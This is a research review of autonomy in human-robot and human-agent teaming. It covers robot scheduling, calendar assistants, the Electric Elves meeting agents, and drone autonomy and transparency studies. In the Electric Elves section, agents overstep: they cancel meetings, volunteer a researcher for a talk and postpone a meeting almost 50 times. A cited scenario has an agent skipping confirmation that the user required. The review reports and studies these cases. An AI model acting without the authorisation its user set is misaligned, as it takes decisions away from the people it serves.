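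This method does not guarantee the best possible schedule, but it is fast. Gombolay, Wilcox and Shah (2018), in *Fast Scheduling of Robot Teams Performing Tasks with Temporospatial Constraints*, found that its schedules were usually within 10% of the optimum and that it could schedule 1,000 jobs for ten workers in about a minute. They intended it for work such as assembling the fuselage of the Boeing 777, where six to eight robots share tools and floor space and a delay to one job may require a new plan for every robot.

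### Where the time went

| Who assigned the jobs | Average planning time | Average assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

The team finished almost six minutes (347 seconds) sooner when the robot assigned all the tasks than when the participant did, but 285 of those seconds were saved in planning. If a team reused the same plan ten times, the saving would average only about 90 seconds a run. The full saving matters most where plans change often, as in the settings Tercio was built for.

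The gain in assembly time is also less certain. The published p-values for robot control against the other two arrangements are 0.01 and 0.02, but these appear to be from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.03 and 0.04. Practice reduced assembly time just as much as robot control did, from an average of 585 seconds in a participant's first round to 519 in the third, although varying the order of the rounds kept this from favouring any one arrangement. Participants planned for the whole team only once, so they might also have planned faster with more practice.

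### Why people gave up control

At the end, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. They did not rate shared control significantly better than full robot control on any questionnaire statement. They also agreed more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible when the robot was in charge, although the researchers had not told them their times.

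Gombolay and colleagues concluded that people value being in an efficient team more than having a say in its schedule. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation that people disliked the planning. Participants had to compare times for three workers and 16 jobs on a blank sheet of paper while trying to be quick, which one called "a headache". Better planning software might have made manual control more attractive without taking any decisions away from people.

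Some participants disagreed with the majority. One wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Another predicted that workers would resent taking orders from a robot and lose enough motivation to cancel out any time it saved. One preferred to choose their own jobs because some were more fun, even if the team finished slightly later. Others suggested that the robot should assign the jobs but let people override it when they felt bored or overwhelmed. The experiment did not test this arrangement, which might have kept most of the time savings.

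People also gave themselves 11–12% more work than the robot gave them, which may be one reason their teams were slower. In their first report of the experiment, Gombolay and colleagues found signs that people who controlled only their own jobs picked ones that did not depend on anyone else, such as fetching and building the same kit. Fourteen of 24 participants worked more independently under shared control than under robot control, compared with nine of 24 under manual control. This difference could be chance, but if it is real, shared control could encourage people to work independently of their teammates.

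### A human in the robot's place

To test whether people would give control to anyone, the researchers repeated the experiment with 24 other participants and a human co-leader instead of the robot. The co-leader fetched at the robot's pace and pretended to plan on paper, while an experimenter ran Tercio out of sight.

Participants felt more liked, understood and appreciated by the human co-leader than participants in the first experiment had felt by the robot. But they did not show the same clear preference for handing over control. The human's level of authority significantly affected ratings of only two statements, one about satisfaction with the team's performance and one about whether the team had worked as fast as possible. The robot's level of authority affected ratings of nine of the 21 statements that participants rated after each round, as well as their willingness to work with it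 again.

The researchers inferred that scheduling authority raises people's opinion of a robot more than their opinion of a person. The difference may be real, but their statistics overstate the evidence for it. The test they used assumes that observations are independent, but they compared each participant in one experiment with each participant in the other. This makes 576 pairs out of only 48 people, so the pairs are not independent.

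When participants shared control with a robot co-leader, they gave themselves about 12% more work than Tercio would have given them, but with a human co-leader they gave themselves about 11% less. The robot's slowness cannot explain the difference, because the human was equally slow. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take and overestimate how long others will need, and do so more with a robot.

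### A task that suited the robot

Based on these results, Gombolay and colleagues recommended giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. But their task was nearly ideal for a scheduler. Everyone agreed that the goal was to finish quickly, and the software had all the rules and each participant's speed from a training round. The goal is much harder to define on a labour ward.

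The robot also never produced a bad schedule, so participants were right to rely on it. But we cannot tell from the experiment whether they would have noticed or taken back control if the robot had started to plan badly. Their preference for robot control is therefore not evidence of calibrated trust.

Each session lasted about 90 minutes, and the participants were students and young professionals who were not at risk of losing their jobs to a robot. Someone who builds the same parts for years may care more about variety, or about keeping a skilled part of the job. The researchers called for longer studies of manufacturing workers.

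### Losing track of the team

Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) soon qualified their advice in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, which tested whether people who let the robot plan knew less about what their team was doing. Twenty students each did the Lego task under just one of the three arrangements. They had three minutes to study the finished schedule before starting. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped them and asked what each team member was doing, had done and would do next. Nobody had warned them about these questions.

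The researchers counted mistakes for each of the three team members and added them up:

Awareness score = jobs wrongly named + jobs missed

If the assistant was building kit A and the participant answered kit D, that counted as two mistakes, one for naming D and one for missing A. A lower score therefore means better awareness.

| Who assigned the jobs | Mistakes about current jobs | Mistakes about completed jobs |
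|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |

People were less aware of the work when the robot assigned all of it, but awareness did not fall steadily as the robot took more control. Awareness of current jobs was significantly lower under robot control than under shared control, but not significantly lower than under manual control. For completed jobs, awareness under robot control was significantly lower only in comparison with manual control. The paper reports no significant differences for the most recent or future jobs. With only about seven people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed some differences, and the sizes of those it found are uncertain.

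Still, the result makes sense, because people have to think about a job to assign it to the assistant but can skim a finished schedule. The result is also more direct evidence of lost awareness than Kaber and Endsley's laboratory experiments, in which letting the computer make a decision sometimes improved understanding.

People's confidence did not closely match their awareness. Those who had assigned all the jobs were more confident about what the team was currently doing than those who had shared the assigning, though the latter made slightly fewer mistakes.

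The experiment ended with the questionnaire, so it did not test whether less aware people would be worse at taking over from the robot. The closest question was who would do the remaining jobs if the robot became unavailable, but the paper gives no scores for it.

Gombolay and colleagues now advised that a person should keep the main authority over the schedule if people are likely to have to step in, or if a poorly informed intervention would have serious consequences. Otherwise, the robot can do the scheduling, which makes the team more efficient. They suggested shared control as a compromise for many settings, but the evidence for it is mixed. People who shared control knew what was happening at the time but remembered completed jobs nearly as badly as those who let the robot do all the scheduling.

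### Preferred jobs and enough to do

A robot that schedules the work can still take people's preferences into account. In another experiment in the same paper, 18 people told the robot whether they preferred fetching or building, and 14 preferred building. The robot then followed their preference in one round, ignored it in another and went against it in a third. People liked the robot best when it followed their preference and least when it went against it.

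However, the amount of work people got also differed between rounds. They averaged 448 seconds of work when the robot went against their preferences, 373 when it followed them and 345 when it ignored them. People tended to rate the robot and the team somewhat more highly when they had more to do, which worked against the benefit of getting their preferred jobs.

A third experiment, also with 18 people, therefore varied preferences and workload separately. Participants got either the jobs they preferred or the other kind, and either a typical amount of work or about half as much. The researchers chose schedules that took the team about the same time overall. According to the table of results, being kept busier improved ratings on 12 of the 21 statements and getting preferred jobs improved them on 10. (The text of the paper gives these two numbers the other way round.)

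People who were busy with jobs they liked also felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, although it had not. Their sense of the team's efficiency evidently depended partly on how they had spent their own time, so it is risky to judge a schedule by asking workers how efficient it felt.

Honouring a worker's preference can backfire if it leaves someone idle. Gombolay and colleagues caution that more work is probably beneficial only up to a point, and that workers with chronic fatigue might welcome idle time.

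### Newer factory and warehouse studies

A recent assembly experiment found the opposite preference. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), 14 students and staff at an Italian research institute each worked with a robot arm to arrange 14 puzzle pieces into two figures. In one round, a screen showed both the person and the robot which piece to place next. In the other, people placed whichever pieces they liked and the robot adapted to their choices.

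In the second arrangement, people could also tell the robot what they wanted in ordinary words. A language model, GPT-5.1, turned each request into numbers that the robot used to choose its next piece:

Cost of a piece = availability × preference × closeness to the person's hand

The robot takes the piece with the lowest cost above zero, where cost is availability × preference × closeness. Availability is 0 if someone has already placed the piece or the robot cannot place it yet, and 1 otherwise. Preference is 0.01 if the person wants the robot to place the piece, 100 if the person wants to place it, and 1 if they have not said. If someone asks the robot to build the tree, an available tree piece right beside their hand has a closeness of 1 and a cost of 1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. An available piece of the other figure, with no stated preference and a closeness of 0.5, has a cost of 1 × 1 × 0.5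 = 0.5, so the robot takes the tree piece.

Twelve of the 14 participants preferred choosing their own tasks, one preferred assigned tasks and one had no preference. When people could choose, teams finished sooner, and people spent less time idle and felt less frustrated. They did not report a significantly higher workload. An experimenter had to tell the system which pieces people had placed, so it was not yet fully automatic.

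This result doesn't contradict Gombolay and colleagues' findings on robot scheduling, because the two robots planned very differently. Tercio accounted for each worker's speed and searched for a fast schedule. In the assigned-task round of Merlo and colleagues' study, a simple rule gave the person the nearest available piece and split the work evenly, at seven pieces each. People had to wait for the robot, which set the pace. When they could choose, they placed 8.7 pieces on average, so taking on extra work probably helped here, whereas it may have slowed the Lego teams. In both studies, people preferred the arrangement that finished sooner, which suggests that the quality of the schedule matters at least as much as who makes it.

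The one person who preferred being assigned tasks trusted the robot because it seemed to be following a strategy to improve the collaboration, although they did not understand the strategy. But the robot's rule did not search for the fastest schedule. People who cannot see how a scheduler assigns tasks may therefore hand over control to a poor one as readily as to a good one.

Some warehouse research also favours flexible arrangements. *Picking the Best Bot* modelled people collecting orders with mobile robots that carry the goods. It compared a policy in which a worker completes a whole order with one robot with a "swarm" policy in which workers switch between robots as they go. The swarm generally processed more orders across more than 12,000 simulated scenarios, according to *Finding the Best Ways for Humans and Robots to Work Together*, a 2026 press release from INFORMS, the operations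 research society that published the study. But the study did not test who should decide the pairings, and a simulation cannot show whether real workers would resent a schedule or lose track of it.

MH&L's *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024) reports a more relevant experiment, in which real order pickers were 8.3% more productive when they led the robots than when the robots led them. The Lego experiment found a gain of about the same size in assembly speed, but from letting the robot schedule the work. The amount of coordination may explain the difference. A picker who works with a robot has few clashes to plan around, whereas three workers who share four stations and depend on each other's kits have many, so a good scheduler can help them more.

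## Calendar assistants: when to act, ask or do nothing

In the Lego experiments, the researchers decided before each round how much the robot would control, but a calendar assistant can choose how much to do for each email or meeting. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for making this choice and describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that used it.

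LookOut worked inside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. Its initial training set contained about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If the probability was lower, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help, and if the probability was very low, it did nothing. When LookOut could not identify a specific time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user.

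Even when LookOut acted without asking, the user could edit the appointment before saving it, so a wrong guess caused little more trouble than having to close a window.

### Two thresholds

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

Expected value = p × value if wanted + (1 − p) × value if unwanted

Suppose the three options have these values:

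| Option | If wanted | If unwanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.2 | p − 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the user wants the appointment, asking first is slightly worse than scheduling it right away, because the user has to answer. If the user doesn't want it, a question is less of a nuisance than an unwanted appointment.

Asking is worth p − 0.2 and doing nothing is worth zero, so asking is better when p is above 0.2. Acting is worth 2p − 1, which is more than asking when p is above 0.8. The agent should therefore do nothing below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. At p = 0.6, for example, acting is worth 0.2 and asking 0.4.

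Now suppose an unwanted action has a value of −5, perhaps because the agent sends invitations to ten colleagues instead of opening a draft. The expected value of acting becomes p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5, which is greater than the expected value of asking, p − 0.2, only when p is above 0.96. The lower threshold stays at 0.2, so the range in which the agent asks is wider and includes many cases where it would previously have acted.

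Questions can also be too annoying to be worth asking. Suppose asking is worth 0.5 when the action is wanted and −0.5 when it is not, so its expected value is p − 0.5. If an unwanted action is worth −1, as before, this is half the expected value of acting. The agent should then act when p is above 0.5, do nothing when it is below, and never ask. If an unwanted action is worth −5, however, asking is still best when p is between 0.5 and 0.9.

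The values also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. He also found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help. The paper reports no test of whether people scheduled meetings better with LookOut than without it.

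### Electric Elves: when nobody answers

LookOut's rule does not account for other people who may be waiting for the user's answer. This became a serious problem for Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California built to manage its own meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how each person had an agent, called Friday, that could postpone a meeting if its user was running late, volunteer the user to give a presentation, and order lunch. Friday contacted people through their computers, mobile phones or handheld devices, some of which also tracked their location.

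The first version of Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about each situation, and asked the user what they wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It learned two decision trees from the answers, one for what to do and one for whether to ask.

When the second tree indicated that Friday should ask the user, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had Friday decide for itself if no answer came within five minutes. This helped, but it also forced Friday to make decisions it had learned to leave to the user. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after such a time-out. Another volunteered Milind Tambe, one of the researchers, for a presentation he didn't want to give.

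Other mistakes came from the learned rules. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each postponement followed a learned rule, but no rule accounted for how much the repeated delays would inconvenience everyone else.

### Planning when to take control back

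The replacement planned a sequence of steps, which Scerri and colleagues call a transfer-of-control strategy. Friday might ask the user, wait ten minutes, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again and finally decide for itself. The best sequence depends on how good the user's and the agent's decisions are likely to be, how soon the user is likely to reply, and what a postponement would cost. It also depends on the cost of delay:

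Value of a decision at time t = quality of the decision − cost of waiting until t

In a simplified example, the user's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 4, so a reply gains 6. Keeping the other attendees waiting loses 1 point in the first five minutes, 2 in the next five and 4 in the five after that, and the loss keeps doubling. Users at their desks took five minutes to reply on average. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, the chance of getting one in any five-minute period is 63%. Waiting five minutes therefore gains an average of 0.63 × 6, or about 3.8 points. This is more than the loss in each of the first two periods but less than the loss in the third, so Friday should take the decision back after ten minutes.

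Users contacted on a handheld device took an hour on average to reply. The chance of a reply within five minutes is then only 8%, which is worth about 0.5, so Friday should not keep people waiting at all. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes would give a 22% chance of a reply, worth about 1.3, without leaving anyone in the meeting room. This would be worthwhile if it inconvenienced people by less than 1.3.

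The researchers calculated similar values for real types of meeting, using estimates of the costs and reply times:

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

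The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones. Asking helped most when the user was likely to reply quickly. When the user was away and the meeting was large, asking was no better than deciding at once. Asking and then waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the best of these situations and far worse in the others. These scores are so low partly because the penalty for waiting was assumed to grow exponentially.

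Friday chose a strategy using a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions with uncertain results. The plan specified an action for each of a meeting's 2,800 possible states, which depended on the time, the user's location, any reply and any earlier postponements. The researchers gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, so Friday could never repeat the earlier run of almost 50 postponements.

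Delay also changes how the seriousness of a mistake affects asking. Under LookOut's rule, the agent asks more when a mistake would be more serious. In tests of Friday's planner, raising the penalty for postponing a meeting made Friday ask more at first and then less. Friday could postpone with little risk when the penalty was low and safely decide against postponing when it was very high, so the user's opinion was worth waiting for only in between. Raising the penalty for keeping people waiting also made Friday ask more and then less, because the penalty eventually became too high to wait for an answer.

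Ten people used the new system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without asking. It did not repeat the serious mistakes of the first version, and most of its remaining errors were minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. Group members sent very few emails about delays.

This evidence from real use is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the users included the researchers who built the system. Some users also adapted to Friday by arriving a minute or two early so that it would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people learning to work around the agent.

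### Where the numbers come from

Neither system could observe the costs in its calculations. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. The Electric Elves researchers estimated the costs, then varied them to see whether Friday's plans changed. Small changes around the chosen values made little difference, but the plans changed abruptly at other values, so the method could be less dependable elsewhere.

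Most people cannot put a number on how bad an unwanted invitation is. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, notes that people can usually describe such harms only in words, such as "hard to undo". Electric Elves let users express some of this knowledge as firm rules. Some rules prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask in certain situations. Friday then looked for the best plan that obeyed the rules. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a similar limit for language-model agents. An agent would still weigh the benefits of acting against the harms, but it could not take an action the user had not authorised, however large the expected benefit.

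An agent can be confident about each part of a request and still be likely enough to have something wrong that it should ask. A voice assistant has to know that someone was talking to it, who was speaking and what they said. If it is 95% sure of each, and the three are independent, the chance that it has everything right is 0.95³, or about 86%. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* considers a case in which the right action is worth 1, and asking a question always clarifies the request but reduces that value by 0.3. Acting at 86% is then justified only if a wrong action loses no more than about 1.1. A calendar agent can likewise overestimate its chance of being right if it treats confidence that the user wants a meeting as confidence that it has the right time and guests.

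Language models also often overestimate their chances of success. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. The agents were still overconfident at the end. These figures concern success at a task, not what a user wants, but they show how the rule could fail. In the original example, an agent with p = 0.77 and no option to ask would act, expecting to gain 0.54. If the true probability were 0.31, it would lose 0.38 on average. With the option to ask, it would ask because 0.77 is below 0.8, and it would gain 0.11 on average. The option to ask protects against some overconfidence, but an agent that was wrongly 97% sure would act without asking even if an unwanted action meant a loss of 5.

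Good probabilities also help only if the agent acts on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether language models declined to answer questions more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, since a penalty doesn't make a question harder. But they kept answering when they should have abstained, and on difficult questions their average score fell below the zero they would have got by never answering. Developers may therefore do better to apply the thresholds in ordinary software than to tell a model the penalties and rely on it to weigh them.

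### Why repeated questions lose value

The simple rule treats each question separately, although the tenth interruption of the day is probably more annoying than the first. In the original example, suppose that earlier questions reduce the value of the next one by c. The expected value of asking becomes p − 0.2 − c, and the agent should ask only when p is between 0.2 + c and 0.8 − c. At c = 0.1, the range is 0.3 to 0.7. At c = 0.3, it disappears because both limits equal 0.5.

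The answers may also become less useful. A question has value only if the answer might change what the agent does. If a user habitually clicks "yes", an unwanted appointment goes ahead anyway and the user has also been interrupted. Asking is then worth 0.8 when the user wants the action and −1.2 when they don't, which in both cases is worse than acting without asking.

Calendar assistants can ask less often if users state their preferences in advance. Microsoft's Copilot can move personal appointments and one-to-one meetings when they conflict with something else. Users choose acceptable times beforehand, and Outlook's notifications show what Copilot has moved. According to Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot*, users can also give Copilot standing rules in ordinary language, such as always declining meetings that conflict with existing ones. Microsoft scheduled this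 feature for release to early-access users in late April 2026.

Standing rules remove many interruptions, but the user has to foresee the exceptions. An agent told to decline every conflicting meeting might turn down a meeting with the division director, like the one Tambe's agent cancelled. Microsoft suggests filtering by person or subject, which helps with exceptions the user has thought of. In the triage experiments, people's decisions barely reflected the priorities they had stated beforehand, so an agent may also need to ask when a rule produces an unusual result.

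An agent can also wait for a better moment to help. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, gave 30 students and professionals scenarios in which an agent offered unrequested help. Even when immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and would not put a deadline at risk, participants preferred in 64.4% of cases that the agent do the work while they slept. This supports Horvitz's view that the value of an offer depends on when it arrives.

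### What users want to confirm

People seem happy for an agent to do most of the work of scheduling, but many want to approve the result before it affects anyone else. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each participant considered nine imagined tasks, each from a different area of life. Among people who wanted at least some help with scheduling appointments and described what they wanted, 76.8% asked the agent to do all or part of the task. Across all tasks, only 8.8% of answers explicitly mentioned keeping approval, a choice or an override.

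These figures do not show that most people would let an agent book appointments unsupervised. Participants could ask for both action and approval in the same answer, and those who didn't mention approval may still have expected it. One participant wanted the agent to find and coordinate times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". On average, fewer than 60 people considered each task, and none of them had to deal with an agent's mistakes.

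Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observed twenty computer science students giving five tasks to OpenClaw, a language-model agent that can read and write files and send messages. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first. The average was 2.55 out of 5 for planning a two-day schedule and 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor. A private schedule is easy to change, but an email reaches someone else and cannot be recalled. By the same reasoning, a calendar agent could draft a plan freely but should ask before sending an invitation. The study did not test invitations, though, and the two tasks differed in several ways.

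The students also wanted to know about harmless actions. Eight of the 20 were surprised that OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a user is unhappy that an agent acted without authorisation, even though it did the job well. Telling the user about the file would probably have been enough, since it is easy to delete.

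Breaking an explicit instruction to ask damages trust more. In one scenario in the study by Oh and colleagues, a user told an agent always to get confirmation before adding language-revision sessions to the calendar. The agent asked on the second day, but on the fourth it added a session without asking and reported it afterwards. The session was correct and didn't conflict with anything. Across scenarios of this kind, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped following the user's wishes about asking. In one sequence, trust began at 4.43 and had recovered only to 3.43 after the agent went back to following those wishes.

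Participants accepted an unnecessary question more readily than an action taken without required approval. They chose between an agent that followed the user's wishes but did incomplete work and one that did complete work but ignored those wishes. When the user had required approval, they chose the agent that followed the user's wishes in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had told the agent to go ahead alone, they chose it in only 15.0%, so most accepted an unnecessary question in return for complete work. This favours asking when an agent is unsure of its authority, although participants judged written scenarios and did not have to answer the same questions every day.

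An agent can also help without making the final decision. *Togedule* (2025) tested a scheduling tool that uses a language model to adjust which meeting times it offers as attendees reply. Attendees reported less mental effort, and organisers made faster and better decisions.

Current agents are not good at judging how much a particular user wants them to do on their own. Oh and colleagues tested nine language models with simulated users over seven to ten simulated days. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference about whether to prepare, suggest or carry out an action only 52.4% of the time. The agents did better with users who wanted to review their work than with those who wanted to delegate it, so they often asked for approval that the user had already given.

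## Unmanned vehicles: more independent agents and more transparent ones

A calendar assistant that asks too many questions is a nuisance, but someone supervising several drones may miss what the others are filming while answering a question about one of them. Armed forces want one person to control several vehicles, so researchers have tried to make the job manageable by testing drones that make more decisions themselves and agents that reveal more about the plans they recommend.

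### Four drones and four levels of autonomy

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) studied autonomy with 41 people, about half of whom had never flown a drone. Each supervised four simulated drones looking for soldiers along possible supply routes. The drones flew themselves, followed scripted rules and photographed the targets they detected. Either the person or the drone then classified each target as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of the five-minute mission, the participant chose a route for a convoy, and only one route was free of enemies.

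Everyone completed one mission at each of four levels of autonomy, in varying order.

| Level | What the drone did after taking a photograph | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Classified the target |
| Advice | Suggested a classification | Selected a classification and confirmed it |
| Consent | Preselected a classification | Confirmed or changed it |
| Veto | Classified the target and marked it as solved | Could review and change it afterwards |

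These are levels 1, 4, 5 and 7 on the ten-level scale of automation. "Veto" is a slightly misleading name, because the person could only correct a classification after the drone had made it.

In each mission, the drones missed two of 26 targets. They also misclassified two of the 24 they found, except in the manual condition. The researchers warned participants to expect mistakes about one time in ten. Participants could watch live video from all four drones and photograph missed targets themselves.

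| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

People identified more targets under consent and veto than under manual control and advice, with less workload and distress. These differences were statistically significant, but the gain was only about one target per mission. If the score counts all 26 targets, the drones alone would have got 22 right, or 84.6%, so people who classified every target themselves did no better than the drones would have.

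Advice helped surprisingly little, given that the drones provided the same information under advice and consent and the person made the final decision in both. But under consent, the menu already showed the drone's answer, which saved a step. Participants also read different wording: under advice, that a drone "thinks" a target is an enemy, and under consent, that it had "marked" the target as one. Some participants thought the drones were more accurate under consent, although the number of mistakes was the same. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that "thinks" made people doubt the advice. If so, the preselected menu and the choice of verb may explain much of the apparent effect of autonomy.

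### Fewer corrections under veto

Scores were similar under consent and veto, but people supervised the drones differently. As autonomy increased, participants corrected fewer misclassifications. They also found fewer missed targets under veto than at any other level. Lack of time probably doesn't explain this, since their workload was no higher under veto than under consent. They may have looked less carefully once the drones could act without their approval.

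Rebensky and colleagues therefore recommend consent for identifying targets. They cite a 2002 experiment with simulated unmanned vehicles that also favoured asking for consent over manual control and full autonomy. But their own evidence for choosing consent over veto is modest. They report no significance tests for the corrections, and a difference of one wrong route versus two means very little. They also write in the discussion that consent led to the most corrected misclassifications, but in the results they describe a steady decline from advice to veto. The better argument for consent is that it added only about 1.5 points of workload, which is worth accepting if a misclassified enemy could endanger a convoy.

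Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the levels. The researchers counted the photographs people took themselves as a sign of distrust, and people took the most at the advice level. This is a poor measure of distrust because the drones missed two targets in every mission, so someone who took no photographs was relying on them too much. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or photograph counts were far from average, which is an awkward choice in a study of trust.

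More autonomy did not make the drones feel more like teammates either. Average ratings of how actively the team coordinated ranged only from 3.21 to 3.38 out of 4, and 10–20% of participants skipped the question at each level of autonomy. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants may not have experienced the arrangement as teamwork.

### Three levels of transparency

None of these drones explained its classifications, so a participant who doubted one had to study the photograph. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, had already proposed a model of what an agent should reveal to its operator. The model, from the US Army Research Laboratory, has three levels, matching the perception, understanding and foresight that make up situation awareness:

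- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

Suppose an agent recommends sending a boat to search a stretch of coast. At level 1, the display shows the boat and its planned route. At level 2, it also shows that the boat is closer than the available drone and has better sensors. At level 3, it adds that the boat should arrive in 12 minutes but that fog might delay it. "Transparency" in this model therefore includes explanations.

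Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result, rather than all three levels. They also expect people to trust an agent less when a display reveals its weaknesses, so transparency may not always increase trust.

### When more information helped

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Participants could catch these mistakes because they received intelligence messages before choosing.

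The basic display showed the plans. A fuller one added the reasons for them, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The fullest also showed uncertainty, for example about how fog would affect speed. This display did not show predicted outcomes, so the experiment tested only part of level 3.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, gives the detailed results. When the display included the agent's reasons, people accepted 87% of the right plans and rejected 67% of the wrong ones, 11 and 12 percentage points more than with the basic display. Also showing uncertainty barely changed acceptance of right plans (89%) but raised rejection of wrong ones to 81%.

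At these rates, a person would make about 5.5 correct decisions in eight missions with the basic display, 6.4 with reasons and 6.9 with uncertainty as well. Always accepting plan A would give five. People with the basic display therefore improved very little on the agent's judgement, while those with the fullest display corrected most of its mistakes. They also accepted more of the right plans, so they were not simply more suspicious, and d′ rose from about 0.8 with the basic display to 2.1 with the fullest.

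The extra information did not increase response times or workload. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one. However, everything the agent revealed about its reasoning was accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. An agent that gives false reasons, or expresses uncertainty about the wrong things, could easily mislead people.

### RoboLeader: when more information did not help

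Another Army experiment found that extra information could undo the benefit of giving reasons. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied RoboLeader, a scripted agent that recommended detours for a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one drone and one unmanned ground vehicle. Sixty people recruited through a university each completed three missions of about half an hour. They also looked for threats in the vehicles' video and answered questions from their command.

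RoboLeader recommended six detours per mission, two of them wrongly. Participants could detect the mistakes from command's messages, such as an update that a hazard had cleared. One group of 20 saw only the recommendation to change route. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

The percentages below combine Bhaskara's figures for the experiment by Mercado and colleagues with the average numbers of mistakes in the RoboLeader experiment.

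| Experiment and information shown | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: plans only | 45% | 76% |
| Plans and reasons | 33% | 87% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 19% | 89% |
| RoboLeader: recommendation only | 54% | 93% |
| Recommendation and reason | 19% | 91% |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 44% | 94% |

People accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong detours when they saw no reasons and 1.14 when they saw reasons. When they also saw the age of the report, the average rose to 2.65. Both changes were statistically significant. Wright and colleagues call the acceptance of wrong advice complacency. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong detours, six had seen no reasons.

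The group that made the fewest of these mistakes also trusted RoboLeader least. Average trust was 54.4 out of 84 with the reason alone, 58.6 without a reason and 61.6 with the age of the report. Only the difference between the groups with and without the age of the report was clearly significant. The pattern still fits Chen and colleagues' warning that transparency should sometimes lower trust, since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time and people had good reason to be wary of it.

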